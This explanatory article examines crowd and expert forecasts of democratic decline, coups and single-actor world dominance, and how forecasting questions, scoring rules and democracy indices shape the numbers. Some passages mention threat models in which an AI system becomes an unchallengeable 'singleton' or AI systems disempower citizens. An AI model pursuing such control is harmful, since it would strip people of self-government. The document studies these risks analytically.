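# Crowd forecasts of AI-enabled dictatorship, coups and single-actor control

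## How a forecasting platform puts a number on a political outcome

Crowd forecasts of AI-enabled dictatorship are probabilities that groups of people assign to political dangers: that a democracy turns authoritarian, that a small group uses advanced AI to stage a coup, that one company, state or AI system comes to dominate the world, or that most of humanity ends up under a tyranny it cannot escape. Some forecasters are hobbyists competing for scores, some are traders with money at stake, and others are experts and proven forecasters whom researchers recruit. Historians can work out a rate for coups by counting past ones, but coups that depend on AI have no such record, so anyone who wants a number has to ask people for their judgement.

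Nobody could score a forecast on "Will AI bring dictatorship?", because two honest people could watch the same events and disagree about the answer. Someone first has to turn the loose idea into an event that can be checked, a step that forecasters call operationalization. Metaculus' *FAQ*, the rulebook of a large forecasting website, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as its example of a bad question. A good one would be what score the country will get for 2050 in a named index of freedom. The answer to the second question can be checked, but it is not quite the same question, and something similar happens to every outcome on the list above.

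### One coup question, taken apart

A simple example is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024), which the American research organisation RAND put to an online crowd on 29 August 2024. RAND uses the political scientists Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, in which people inside the state use illegal and open means to overthrow the chief executive. The deadline is "in the next six months", but the question stayed open for more than thirteen months and RAND scored it in successive periods, so the six-month window seems to have moved forward over time. Metaculus, by contrast, asks question writers to state the date in the text.

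The resolution criteria are the written rules that determine the answer. For a Yes, news reports had to show that the plotters had removed the leadership, taken control of the government and army, and held on without serious early resistance. A "self-coup", in which a lawful leader stays in power by illegal means, counted. Mercenaries counted only if they worked for someone inside the state. Civil wars, popular uprisings, and changes to a constitution or to laws that damage democracy did not count. For this question, RAND classified the Chadian army's installation of the dead president's son in 2021 as a coup, although the US government had declined to call it one.

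The person or body that then applies the rules is the resolver, in this case RAND. The case it had to resolve, Madagascar, was not entirely clear-cut. Weeks of youth-led protest there ended in October 2025 with a military overthrow that had popular backing, according to EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026). An uprising alone would have left the question open. But an elite army unit, CAPSAT, declared that it had seized power, its commander became the new leader, and RAND resolved the question Yes. RAND's note gives the date as "Sunday, 12 September", evidently an error for 12 October, the day the question closed. Such errors can matter because RAND does not score forecasts made after a coup has begun.

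Some questions end without an answer. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, and they mark one as Ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, as when nobody could establish whether at least a hundred Russian troops had entered Kyiv in 2022. They annul a question if the facts are clear but the question itself is flawed. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether Russia would order a "general mobilization", which did not fit well with the partial mobilization that Russia ordered. In both cases, nobody receives a score. Conditional forecasts give a probability on the assumption that something else happens, and the platform also routinely annuls them if it doesn't.

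Metaculus likens a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, and they include default rules. If a source disappears, administrators look for an equivalent or annul the question. They also require a yes-or-no question to have a clear way to resolve to each answer, which is hard when the event might remove whoever would resolve it.

### Where the number comes from

RAND's crowd of 95 forecasters put the probability of a coup at 53% in the first scored period, in September 2024. Its forecast drifted down to 41% by March 2025 and finished at 28%, so the reading depended heavily on its date. The coup happened after the final forecast, but that doesn't make 28% a mistake, since events with that probability should happen more than one time in four.

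Platforms differ in how they calculate a forecast and how they reward forecasters. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", which is the weighted median of each person's latest forecast. Newer forecasts get more weight, and the median is the point with half the total weight on either side. Metaculus mostly rewards forecasters with scores, leaderboard places and medals, though some tournaments add prize money. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a blog post on a set of 153 questions about American democracy, mentions $10,000 in prize money.

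Suppose three people give equally weighted forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20%. The median is 60%. If the lowest forecaster drops to 1%, the median stays at 60%, while the average falls from 53% to 47%. Using the median gives some protection against large groups of partisans trying to move the forecast, though Astral Codex Ten would prefer a market, where other people can profit by correcting them.

Two other Metaculus rules affect long-range political questions. By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime, or five years on a fifty-year question, unless the forecaster renews it. Forecasters also cannot enter a probability below 0.1% on a yes-or-no question.

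A prediction market gets its number from trading. A "Yes" share pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 28 cents implies a 28% chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% values that share at 10 cents, and so sells it or pays 72 cents for a "No" share that seems worth 90. Either trade pushes the "Yes" price down. Buyers and sellers rarely quote the same price, so forecasts usually use the midpoint between the two quotes.

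Manifold uses play money and lets its users write the questions. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money and handle billions of dollars in trades a month, but an analysis in Asterisk (2026) by a former technology chief of Metaculus found that about 90% of Kalshi's volume was sports betting and over 80% of Polymarket's was sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. The median market on risks such as wars and bank failures had attracted $82,000 in trades. Betting real money on distant questions has a further cost, because traders must tie up their money until the question resolves.

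Researchers can also choose their forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, invites superforecasters (generalists with high accuracy in earlier tournaments) and subject experts, pays them to take part, sometimes with added prizes, and usually reports the median of each group. These panellists answer questions that bettors would find too dull. But the panels are small, and their forecasts depend on who is invited. Reporting the median also matters for unlikely disasters. If five panellists say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the average is nearly 16%. The median almost ignores the one alarmed panellist, which is sensible if that person's estimate is wild but discards useful information if they know something.

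### Why a forecaster should say what they believe

Asking for a probability is easy; getting an honest one takes some design. A common tool is the Brier score, which *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a short teaching note, gives as a squared error:

(forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The African crowd's final forecast of 28% scored (0.28 − 1)², or about 0.52, because a coup happened. Without a coup, it would have scored about 0.08.

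A forecaster who privately thinks a coup has a 10% chance can announce any figure. Their expected penalty for a given figure is 0.1 times the penalty if a coup happens plus 0.9 times the penalty if it doesn't.

| Announced forecast | Penalty if there is a coup | Penalty if there is none | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1000 |
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
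| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 0.1000 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% minimizes the expected penalty by announcing 10%, and this holds against every other possible forecast, not just those in the table. If q is the announced forecast, the expected penalty is 0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9q², which rearranges to 0.09 + (q − 0.1)². The 0.09 comes from the uncertainty of the event, which the forecaster cannot reduce. The squared term is the extra penalty for announcing something other than 10%, and it is zero only at 10%.

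A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Some plausible formulas lack it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to what happened. When forecasting whether a die will land on six, a forecaster would average 0.72 points by honestly saying 17%, but 0.80 by understating the chance as 5%.

Although the Brier score is proper, it only weakly discourages misreporting near zero, where most of the forecasts on world domination and global tyranny sit. A forecaster who believes an event has a 1% chance but reports 0.1% raises their expected Brier penalty by less than 1%. A logarithmic rule penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the true outcome, and under it the same understatement raises the expected penalty by about 25%. Metaculus gives this greater sensitivity below 10% and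 above 90% as its reason for basing its scores on logarithms.

A question such as "Will there be a coup before 2030?" can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days before resolution, a forecaster could start near 100%, score very well if a coup happened early, and lower the forecast later if it didn't. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the question's whole planned life and counts each day after an early resolution as zero.

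All of this assumes that the question will resolve correctly whatever happens. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* notes that standard rules can score a forecast only after the event has resolved. The expected penalty in the table combines the penalties for a coup and for no coup. If a coup would leave nobody to record it, only the no-coup column counts, and the best forecast to announce is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. An ordinary coup abroad doesn't cause this problem, because the people who carry it out, like the soldiers in Madagascar, don't control RAND's website.

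### Three indices that settle questions

Unlike a coup, the gradual decay of a democracy usually has no date, so many question writers use a democracy index, a yearly rating of countries' political systems, to judge whether it has happened.

The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Democracy Index 2022* (2023) rates 167 countries on 60 indicators, using expert assessments and opinion surveys. The indicators fall into five categories: elections and pluralism, civil liberties, the functioning of government, participation, and political culture. A country's overall score, out of ten, is the average of its five category scores. A country is a full democracy if it scores above 8, a flawed democracy if it scores above 6 and up to 8, a hybrid regime if it scores above 4 and up to 6, and authoritarian if it scores 4 or below. The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* (2026) reports the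 same boundaries for the latest edition.

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four types. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough. An electoral democracy holds elections that are, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that restrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law. V-Dem's best estimate for 2025 is 87 democracies, but measurement error would allow anything from 74 to 95. The project recalculates its scores for all past years with each release, so a careful question writer specifies which edition counts.

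Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, awards 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, 10 for political rights and 15 for civil liberties. The totals determine whether a country is labelled Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* (2026) describes a separate label, "electoral democracy", for countries that score at least 7 of the 12 points for elections, 20 of the 40 for political rights and 30 of the 60 for civil liberties. Analysts propose the scores and defend them before advisers, and Freedom House staff make the final decisions.

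The answer to a forecasting question can depend on which index it uses. For 2025, V-Dem counts 87 democracies, Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says* gives 80 full and flawed democracies, and Democracy Without Borders reports 106 electoral democracies from Freedom House's data.

The United States is the case most forecasters care about. For the same year, V-Dem stopped classifying it as a liberal democracy, EIU still rated it a flawed democracy with a score of 7.65, and Freedom House still rated it Free with 81 points out of 100 (L'Orient Today, *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*, 2026). Its EIU score would have to fall another 1.65 points to enter the hybrid category. The largest fall in any country's EIU score in 2025 was 0.66, in Guinea-Bissau, where officers deposed the president in late November. A country that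 starts near the bottom has less room to fall, but the comparison still suggests that a lot would have to go wrong before a question tied to EIU's categories resolved Yes for the United States.

### Four outcomes that people run together

Democratic decline in one country is a process, and an elected government can drive it through laws and appointments without seizing power illegally. Nord and colleagues call this decline backsliding when it starts in a democracy, and breakdown only if the country becomes an autocracy. A coup is an event that changes who rules, or keeps a ruler in place illegally, and it can remove either a dictator or a fairly elected president.

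A country's democracy score can fall sharply without a coup, and may fall only slightly after one. America had neither a military coup nor a self-coup in 2025, yet V-Dem has recorded only six larger one-year falls on its liberal democracy index since 2000. Five of those came with military coups, two of them in Thailand, and the sixth with a self-coup. Madagascar had a coup, but its EIU score fell by only 0.27. RAND's criteria separate coups from democratic decline by excluding constitutional changes that harm democracy.

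Worldwide totalitarian rule is a far stronger claim than either. A totalitarian government tries to control nearly all of public and private life and permits no opposition. None of the three indices has a category for this, and V-Dem's lowest class includes Kuwait and Morocco as well as North Korea. By V-Dem's count, 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2025, so a question about "most of the world under authoritarian rule" could already resolve Yes, even though the world is nowhere near a global totalitarian order.

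Dominance by one actor describes how many powers are at the top, not how they treat the people below. Philosophers use the term "singleton" for a single decision-making power that no rival can challenge, which might be a state, a company or an AI system. An AI-enabled coup in a leading country could be a step towards a singleton, but most coups would leave the world's other powers in place. A singleton might govern lightly, or even answer to voters. Worldwide totalitarianism is also possible without a singleton. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, three totalitarian superstates share the world, and none can defeat the other two.

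## Questions on democracies becoming authoritarian, and how AI's part is isolated

To make "dictatorship" checkable for a single country, question writers usually either list things a dictator might do, such as dissolving the legislature, or rely on a democracy index downgrading the country. Hardly any of these questions mention AI. Forecasters who think AI will help an aspiring autocrat can give higher probabilities, but nobody can tell afterwards how much of a 20% forecast was due to AI and how much to who was president at the time.

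### A checklist for American dictatorship

Metaculus' "Will the United States become a dictatorship by 2100?" begins with Encyclopaedia Britannica's definition, in which one person or a small group holds absolute power without effective constitutional limits. Absolute power is hard to observe, so the rules use six criteria instead, and the question resolves Yes if any two are met. Most of the six could occur in a country that was still democratic. Manifold's question of the same name copies the full text.

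| Criterion | How a democracy could meet it |
|---|---|
| Suspension or abolition of the Constitution for more than 365 days | A convention writes a new democratic constitution |
| Suspension or abolition of Congress or the Supreme Court for more than 365 days | The new constitution has a parliament or a different top court |
| Suspension or abolition of presidential term limits for any length of time | An amendment repeals the limit, which the country lacked before 1951 |
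| Presidential power to pass laws without the consent of Congress | Congress grants temporary decree powers in an emergency |
| A rating of "Not Free" from Freedom House or "authoritarian" from EIU | Very hard to meet, though a collapsed state with no dictator might |
| One-party state, according to Wikipedia | Wikipedia's editors start using the label more loosely |

The question would resolve Yes if a peaceful convention abolished both the Constitution and Congress to make the country a parliamentary republic, even though no dictator had taken power.

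A real dictatorship could also fail to meet the checklist. Russia meets the index criterion, because EIU rates it authoritarian. But it still has a constitution, a multiparty parliament, a supreme court and a formal limit on presidential terms, which a 2020 amendment reset for Vladimir Putin. Whether Russia would meet a second criterion depends on whether that reset counts as a suspension, and on how much lawmaking a president can do by decree. If an American president ruled in the same way, the question could be hard to resolve.

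The Manifold copy put the chance of an American dictatorship at 31% in May 2025 and 26% in November 2025. It had 14 traders both times, and total trading grew only from 281 to 293 units of play money. The five-point drop therefore took about 12 units of trading, roughly 1% of the 1,000 units Manifold gave new users. The 26% is weak evidence of what any large group believes, and it is not a Metaculus forecast, although Metaculus supplied the wording. Spread evenly over the 74 years that remained, it comes to about 0.4% a year.

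### Waiting for an index to downgrade the country

Questions tied to an index leave less room for dispute over how they resolve. Manifold's *Will the Economist Intelligent Unit stop classifying the United States* resolves Yes if the EIU classifies the country as a hybrid or authoritarian regime in any edition of its index published before 2030. As of October 2025, its 20 traders put the probability at 18%, and Metaculus forecasters put it at 25% on a question about the same downgrade.

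Both numbers look high. EIU (2026) lowered the American score by 0.2 points in its 2025 edition, released on 7 April. Only three more editions are due before 2030, so the score would have to drop by an average of 0.55 points in each to reach the hybrid category, nearly three times the latest fall. It would not fall that far at its present rate, though a sudden rupture could cause such a drop.

Questions with longer deadlines drew even fewer people, and their forecasts were inconsistent. By September 2024, 16 traders on Manifold's *Will the United States degrade into a 'Hybrid Regime'* had priced a downgrade before 2040 at 33%. By January 2025, the 33 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States drop below a 7 in the Democracy index* gave a 30% chance of a score under 7 by 2040. A country must drop below 7 before it can become a hybrid regime, so the hybrid regime forecast should have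 been the lower of the two.

A further 51 people forecast the score itself on Metaculus' *What will be the Democracy Index of the United States in 2040?*. Their median, also from January 2025, was 7.3, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 6.55 to 7.86. A score of 7.3 would mean a weaker democracy, but one still some way above the hybrid category.

The choice of index matters more than any of this. According to Pew Research Center, the American score fell during 2025 by less than 3% on EIU's index and from 84 to 81 on Freedom House's, but from 0.75 to 0.57 on V-Dem's liberal democracy index. That 24% drop moved the country from 20th to 51st in V-Dem's ranking, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* (2026).

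On Manifold, a user called Siebe created a market on whether the US will still be a liberal democracy at the end of Trump's term, according to V-Dem. With 209 traders, the probability of Yes had fallen to 10% by June 2026, after V-Dem removed the "liberal" label in March. V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) points out, so the market doesn't imply a 90% chance that American democracy ends. Traders mostly expect that courts and Congress won't have regained enough hold over the president for the label to return, which is far short of dictatorship.

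### Sixteen countries out of thirty

Alyssa Vance argued in a blog post, *The Dictatorship Problem*, that most democratic Western countries would quite likely become fascist dictatorships within a decade. One reply complained that Vance hadn't specified which countries or when. Manifold's *Will the majority of Western democracies cease to be de facto democratic* specifies both. The market takes its list of Western countries from political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1996 book *The Clash of Civilizations*, leaving out microstates, Latin America and the Orthodox world. EIU's index rated all 30 remaining countries full or flawed democracies when the market opened. The market resolves Yes if any edition of the index up to the one for 2033 rates a majority of them hybrid or authoritarian.

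The market's author set unusually detailed rules for border changes. If Tasmania left Australia, it would count as 2.1% of a country, and if India annexed half of Germany by population, India would count as one and a half countries. If the index disappeared, the author would choose the next best alternative after talking to the traders.

The criteria are both looser and stricter than Vance's claim. A hybrid regime is enough for a Yes, and many of those are not fascist dictatorships. But one of the post's main examples of fascism was Viktor Orbán's Hungary, which EIU rated a flawed democracy. Hungary's score rose from 6.64 to 6.72 in the market's first year, and by the market author's count none of the 30 countries had fallen by then. The market might therefore resolve No even in a world that Vance would call largely fascist, though Vance bet on Yes.

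The price was 10% with 89 traders by April 2025 and 6% with 90 by October 2025. Even 6% is hard to explain if the 30 countries' fates are independent. Each country would need about a 38% chance of losing its rating for the chance of a majority losing theirs to reach 6%, and 38% is implausible for countries such as Norway or New Zealand. The price makes sense if traders fear one large shock, such as a war, that would bring many democracies down together, or if too few people care enough to push it lower. One commenter put the chance below 1%, and the market's author agreed that the outcome was very unlikely and invited the commenter to bet the price down.

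A forecast can depend as much on where the question sets its threshold as on what people fear. Manifold's *Will 40% of world’s population or more live in authoritarian regimes* stood at 82% with seven traders by April 2025, but the EIU's figure for 2023 was already 39.4%, just below the threshold.

### American readings from October 2025 to March 2026

Two posts on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by weighing evidence, collected forecasts on American democracy. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* (2025) reported the forecasts as they stood on 8 October 2025. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* (2026) compared the forecasts from that day with those from 5 March 2026 and argued that prediction markets misprice slow democratic decline. The posts give different October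 values for four of the nine questions.

| Question | Platform | 8 Oct 2025, per October post | 8 Oct 2025, per March post | 5 Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIU stops classifying the US as a democracy before 2030 | Metaculus | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| US still a liberal democracy at end of Trump's term (V-Dem) | Manifold | 61% | 69% | 40% |
| Trump's second term is "the end of Democracy as we know it" | Manifold | 48% | 26% | 23% |
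| Trump in power beyond 2028 | Metaculus | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Trump wins the 2028 election | Polymarket | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Trump seriously attempts a third term | Manifold | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Trump, if elected in 2024, runs again in 2028 or 2032 | Manifold | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| Civil war before 2031 | Metaculus | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Civil war before 2030 | Manifold | 13% | 13% | 8% |

The largest disagreement is about the price of Manifold's *Will Trump 2.0 be the end of Democracy as we know it?*, and the October post is probably right. The market was at 43% with 545 traders by July 2025, and a commenter under the March post remembered a price in the 40s on 8 October. By February 2026, it had dropped to 25% with 757 traders. The 26% in the March post looks like a later price listed under the wrong date.

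The correction weakens the March post's claim that forecasters hardly reacted to events. The post based this on the median question moving by only three points. With the October post's figures, the median is five points, and the "end of Democracy" market moved by 25 points, towards less alarm. Six of the nine forecasts became less worrying over the five months, and two became more worrying. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar drift in Metaculus' Democracy Threat Index, whose questions cover abuses such as a party keeping an opponent off a state ballot. Its expected level for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled around 39%.

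By contrast, the V-Dem market fell, though politics may not explain the whole fall. According to the March post, a proposed change to the market's resolution criteria triggered an 18-point drop.

Loose wording also makes the "end of Democracy" price hard to interpret. The market's examples include martial law, a run for a third term, and ignoring a material order of the Supreme Court. It resolves Yes if several major news organisations declare a fundamental ending. A trader who expects a constitutional crisis that democracy survives could still buy Yes. The two civil war questions differ for a similar reason. Metaculus counts a civil war only after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act and at least 500 people have died in combat within six months.

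A former top-ranked Manifold trader complained under the October post that these markets' criteria were far from how people naturally understood the questions, and suggested replacements. One was whether Trump would be president on 1 March 2029 without a constitutional amendment, which the trader expected to stay under 5%. Another would list ten opponents and judges in advance and ask whether at least four would be in prison or murdered by the end of 2028. Another commenter doubted that anyone could have picked the right names before past self-coups. AI came up only once in that discussion of how a takeover might happen, when a commenter called it "a wild card" that would probably favour Trump.

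### A panel that forecasts with and without rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025, does separate out AI's part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists from non-profit groups. About 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters also answer the survey. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% in a year of a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament. The experts wrote out their reasons and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds.

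The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the round included a question on how many of the world's ten largest economies EIU will classify as authoritarian by 2040. EIU now classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

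With no assumption about AI, both the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the count to stay near two. The institute then asked for forecasts assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, meaning that AI can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that four or more of the ten would be authoritarian, and a 5% chance of five or more.

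That is a strong claim about countries most people consider safe. The American score would have to fall by another 3.65 points, to 4 or below, because a hybrid rating would not count. Over fifteen years, that is about 0.24 points a year, only slightly faster than the fall in 2025, so a steady decline at roughly that rate would be enough if nothing reversed it.

Panellists who gave higher counts argued that rapid AI progress strengthens tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, mostly by adding less democratic ones. The second argument helps explain how the main forecast can stay near two while the chance of a much worse result becomes substantial.

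The figures don't show that AI raises the expected number of authoritarian powers from two to four, because the "about two" is the middle of a forecast and the 25% describes the upper end. A panellist could think two is the most likely count under rapid progress as well. Measuring how much difference AI makes would require the chance of four or more in the slow scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't give that figure. The summary also omits the superforecasters' answer under rapid progress. It does give figures in both scenarios for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050, to which the median expert assigns a probability of 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

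The 25% may also be inexact. LEAP often asks for percentiles, so a panellist gives the count they think has a 25% chance of being exceeded, rather than the probability of a given count. Because countries are counted in whole numbers, someone who answers four might put the chance of four or more at 25% or at 40%. If the institute got its figure this way, "at least a quarter" would be a safer reading.

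The institute describes the result as two of today's eight large democracies becoming authoritarian. But if the question counts whichever ten economies are largest in 2040, the number of autocracies could also rise because one grew into the top ten, or fall because Russia dropped out.

In an earlier round, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance, slow progress 28%, and a moderate scenario the rest. If the chance of four or more authoritarian powers is 25% under rapid progress, that scenario contributes about six percentage points to the overall risk, which is consistent with a main forecast of two.

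The 23%, however, is only a rough stand-in for a probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post, points out that the institute had asked what share of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. A forecaster who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even if they were almost certain that most panellists would reject it. The LEAP team corrected its wording after the complaint.

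### Why the gap need not be AI's doing

If the institute published the missing slow-progress figure and it were 15%, the chance of four or more authoritarian powers would be ten points higher under rapid progress. It would still be wrong to conclude that AI causes the difference, or that slowing AI down would remove it.

A conditional forecast may not isolate the effect of an event, because the worlds in which the event happens may differ in other ways too. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives a real example from 2022. Play-money traders put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone might well lead to a launch, but declaring one might also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive and would take other dangerous steps anyway.

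Rivalry between great powers could play the same role here. It might push governments to invest heavily in AI and separately give them reasons to seize emergency powers. In the hypothetical example below, AI has no effect on politics.

| | Intense rivalry | Little rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this world | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of rapid AI progress in it | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of four or more authoritarian powers in it | 30% | 5% |

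Rapid progress happens in 25% of cases, and 80% of those have intense rivalry. The chance of four or more authoritarian powers given rapid progress is 0.8 × 30% plus 0.2 × 5%, or 25%. Without rapid progress, only 40% of cases have intense rivalry, and the same calculation gives 15%. An honest forecaster who believed all this would report a ten-point gap between the two conditions, even though a government that halted AI research would not change the risk.

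The forecasts could instead understate the harm that AI does, because rapid AI progress may be more likely in a world of open trade and stable, well-funded universities, where democracies are safer to begin with.

Cause and effect could be partly reversed. A government no longer constrained by its courts and legislature might build data centres faster because nobody could object. LEAP's dates reduce this problem, since the AI progress has to come by 2030 and the political count runs to 2040. But a democracy could start to decay in 2027, speed up AI as a result, and lose its rating as a democracy a decade later. Dynomight also notes that putting the proposed cause first does not rule out hidden common causes such as rivalry.

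Experts who cite surveillance and censorship in their written reasons are clearly thinking of ways AI could make a democracy authoritarian, so some of their higher forecast probably reflects AI's own effect, though their reasons can't show how much. The institute says only that its scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk from rapid progress.

The reliable way to isolate AI's effect is to assign the condition at random, as in a drug trial, but nobody can randomize how fast AI advances. Researchers could instead ask for forecasts under rapid and slow AI progress, each with and without a great-power war. If the gap between the rapid-progress and slow-progress forecasts were the same with and without a war, war would be a poor explanation for it. Dynomight doubts that such controls work well in practice, because the question writers have to control for every important common cause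 but not for anything that AI itself brings about. Holding mass surveillance fixed, for instance, would hide one of the main ways the panellists expect AI to cause harm.

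## Questions on coups, and what a question on an AI-enabled coup would need

The rate of past coups gives a rough check on a coup forecast. When the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened its Africa question in August 2024, its background text listed nine coups on the continent since the start of 2020. If coups came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any six-month period would be about 62%. The crowd's opening forecast of 53% was a little lower, which was sensible after a year without a coup.

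Nobody can do that calculation for AI-enabled coups. A question about one has to take its definition of a coup from existing questions and add a test for AI's role.

### Who can stage a coup, and how far it has to go

Existing questions differ on who can stage a coup. RAND requires a plotter inside the state, as does Polymarket's question on a coup attempt in Russia during 2026, which had 75 traders in May 2026. The Polymarket question counts only efforts by "military, security forces, or other state actors", according to the copy of its text on the market-data site Struct. Under either wording, a company chief who seized a government without help from officials would not count as staging a coup.

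The Cline Center, a research group at the University of Illinois, keeps the largest global registry of coups and doesn't require plotters to hold a state position. Its *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) gives five tests. Someone must have initiated the event, and the target must have real control over national policy. The threat to the target's hold on power must be credible, the means illegal or irregular, and the effort organised. In an "auto-coup", a chief executive illegally seizes extra powers. In a "dissident coup", the plotters are a small group of discontents, who can include business owners. The center records a plot as a conspiracy if the authorities stop it before anyone acts, and as an attempt if the plotters act and fail.

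Questions also differ on how successful the plotters must be. RAND requires firm control of the government and army. For Manifold's *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025*, 24 hours in control is enough if international media and analysts widely call the event a coup.

Manifold's *Will elements of the Trump administration attempt a coup* requires only an attempt and uses the Cline Center's definition. It resolves Yes if even one member of the administration tries, by organised and illegal means, to keep executive power past the term limit, displace the authority of Congress or the courts, or stop a lawful transfer of power. Manifold put the probability at 35% in February 2026, with 13 traders, and at 38% in April, with 15. In March, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 3% chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028. The two forecasts are compatible because a failed scheme by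 one cabinet official would be enough for the Manifold question to resolve Yes.

Manifold's *Will there be a coup attempt against Donald Trump* covers the same presidency but almost the opposite event, a serious effort to take the executive branch from Trump by force. An assassination alone would not count, nor would the cabinet's use of the 25th Amendment or a plot that nobody acted on. A president's self-coup cannot count either, so an estimate of "the chance of a coup attempt in America" has to specify who would be attempting the coup.

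### The Coup-o-meter

In November 2020, Metaculus' *Will the Coup-o-meter enter "Attempted Coup" or "Coup" territory* (2020) depended on whether the needle on the Coup-o-meter website would reach either zone by 1 February 2021. Dissent & Company, a group of designers and organisers who make tools for democracy campaigns, ran the site. Its team defined a coup as an undemocratic seizure of power backed by violence or the threat of it. They moved the needle towards a coup or towards democracy based on trends and momentum in verified news stories. They moved it towards a coup when President Trump refused to promise a peaceful transfer of power, and back towards democracy when his lawsuits failed.

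The meter therefore measured a small activist team's judgement of how close the country was to a coup. Forecasters had to predict both political events and how this team would interpret them. When the question closed on 1 January 2021, the 96 forecasters put the probability at 9%, with a range of 5% to 18%. Five days later a mob stormed the Capitol, and the question resolved Yes.

On Metaculus' baseline score, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets zero and a perfect one gets 100. The crowd got −208.6, about what a constant forecast of 12% would have scored. Its peer score, which compares the community prediction with the individual forecasters, was −17.4, though both scores cover only one question. The median did slightly worse than the average forecaster, probably because a few forecasters gave much higher probabilities and the median gave them little weight.

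The scholars took longer than the activists to classify the January 6th attack. On 8 January, the Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) answered "Maybe" to whether it was an attempted coup. The attack clearly met three of the five tests, but researchers did not yet know what the attackers intended or how far they had organised in advance. On 27 January, the Cline Center (2021) classified the attack as an attempted dissident coup. In December 2022, after witnesses had testified under oath to a House committee, the center added that it was also an attempted auto-coup because of the president's part in it.

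If Metaculus had used the Cline Center as its resolver, the question would have resolved Yes five days before its deadline. A question about a self-coup with the same deadline would have resolved No, and the center would have contradicted that answer 22 months later. The Manifold question on the Trump administration has the same weakness, since someone must substantiate the attempt by 20 January 2029. If the events of 6 January happened again on the same day in 2029, the two weeks left might not be enough, because the center's published answer was still "Maybe" two weeks after the original attack.

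### Questions that already mention AI

Web searches found no crowd question that names AI as the means of a coup, though they could easily have missed a small market. The closest wording is in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One entry is about a future in which AI can do any intellectual work. The question is how the risk of a US official attempting an "AI-facilitated coup" would change if the law restricted such AI to the government and trusted organisations instead of letting anyone buy it. The list gives no forecast and does not define "AI-facilitated". Even with a definition, nobody could resolve the question, because only one of the two policies can happen.

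The platform question closest to an AI-enabled coup is Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*. It comes from *Conditional Trees*, a study in which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk. The question resolves Yes if AI systems do any one of five things, such as keep 1% of a country's people from their money for a year or stop 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The other three concern travel, internet access, and housing or jobs.

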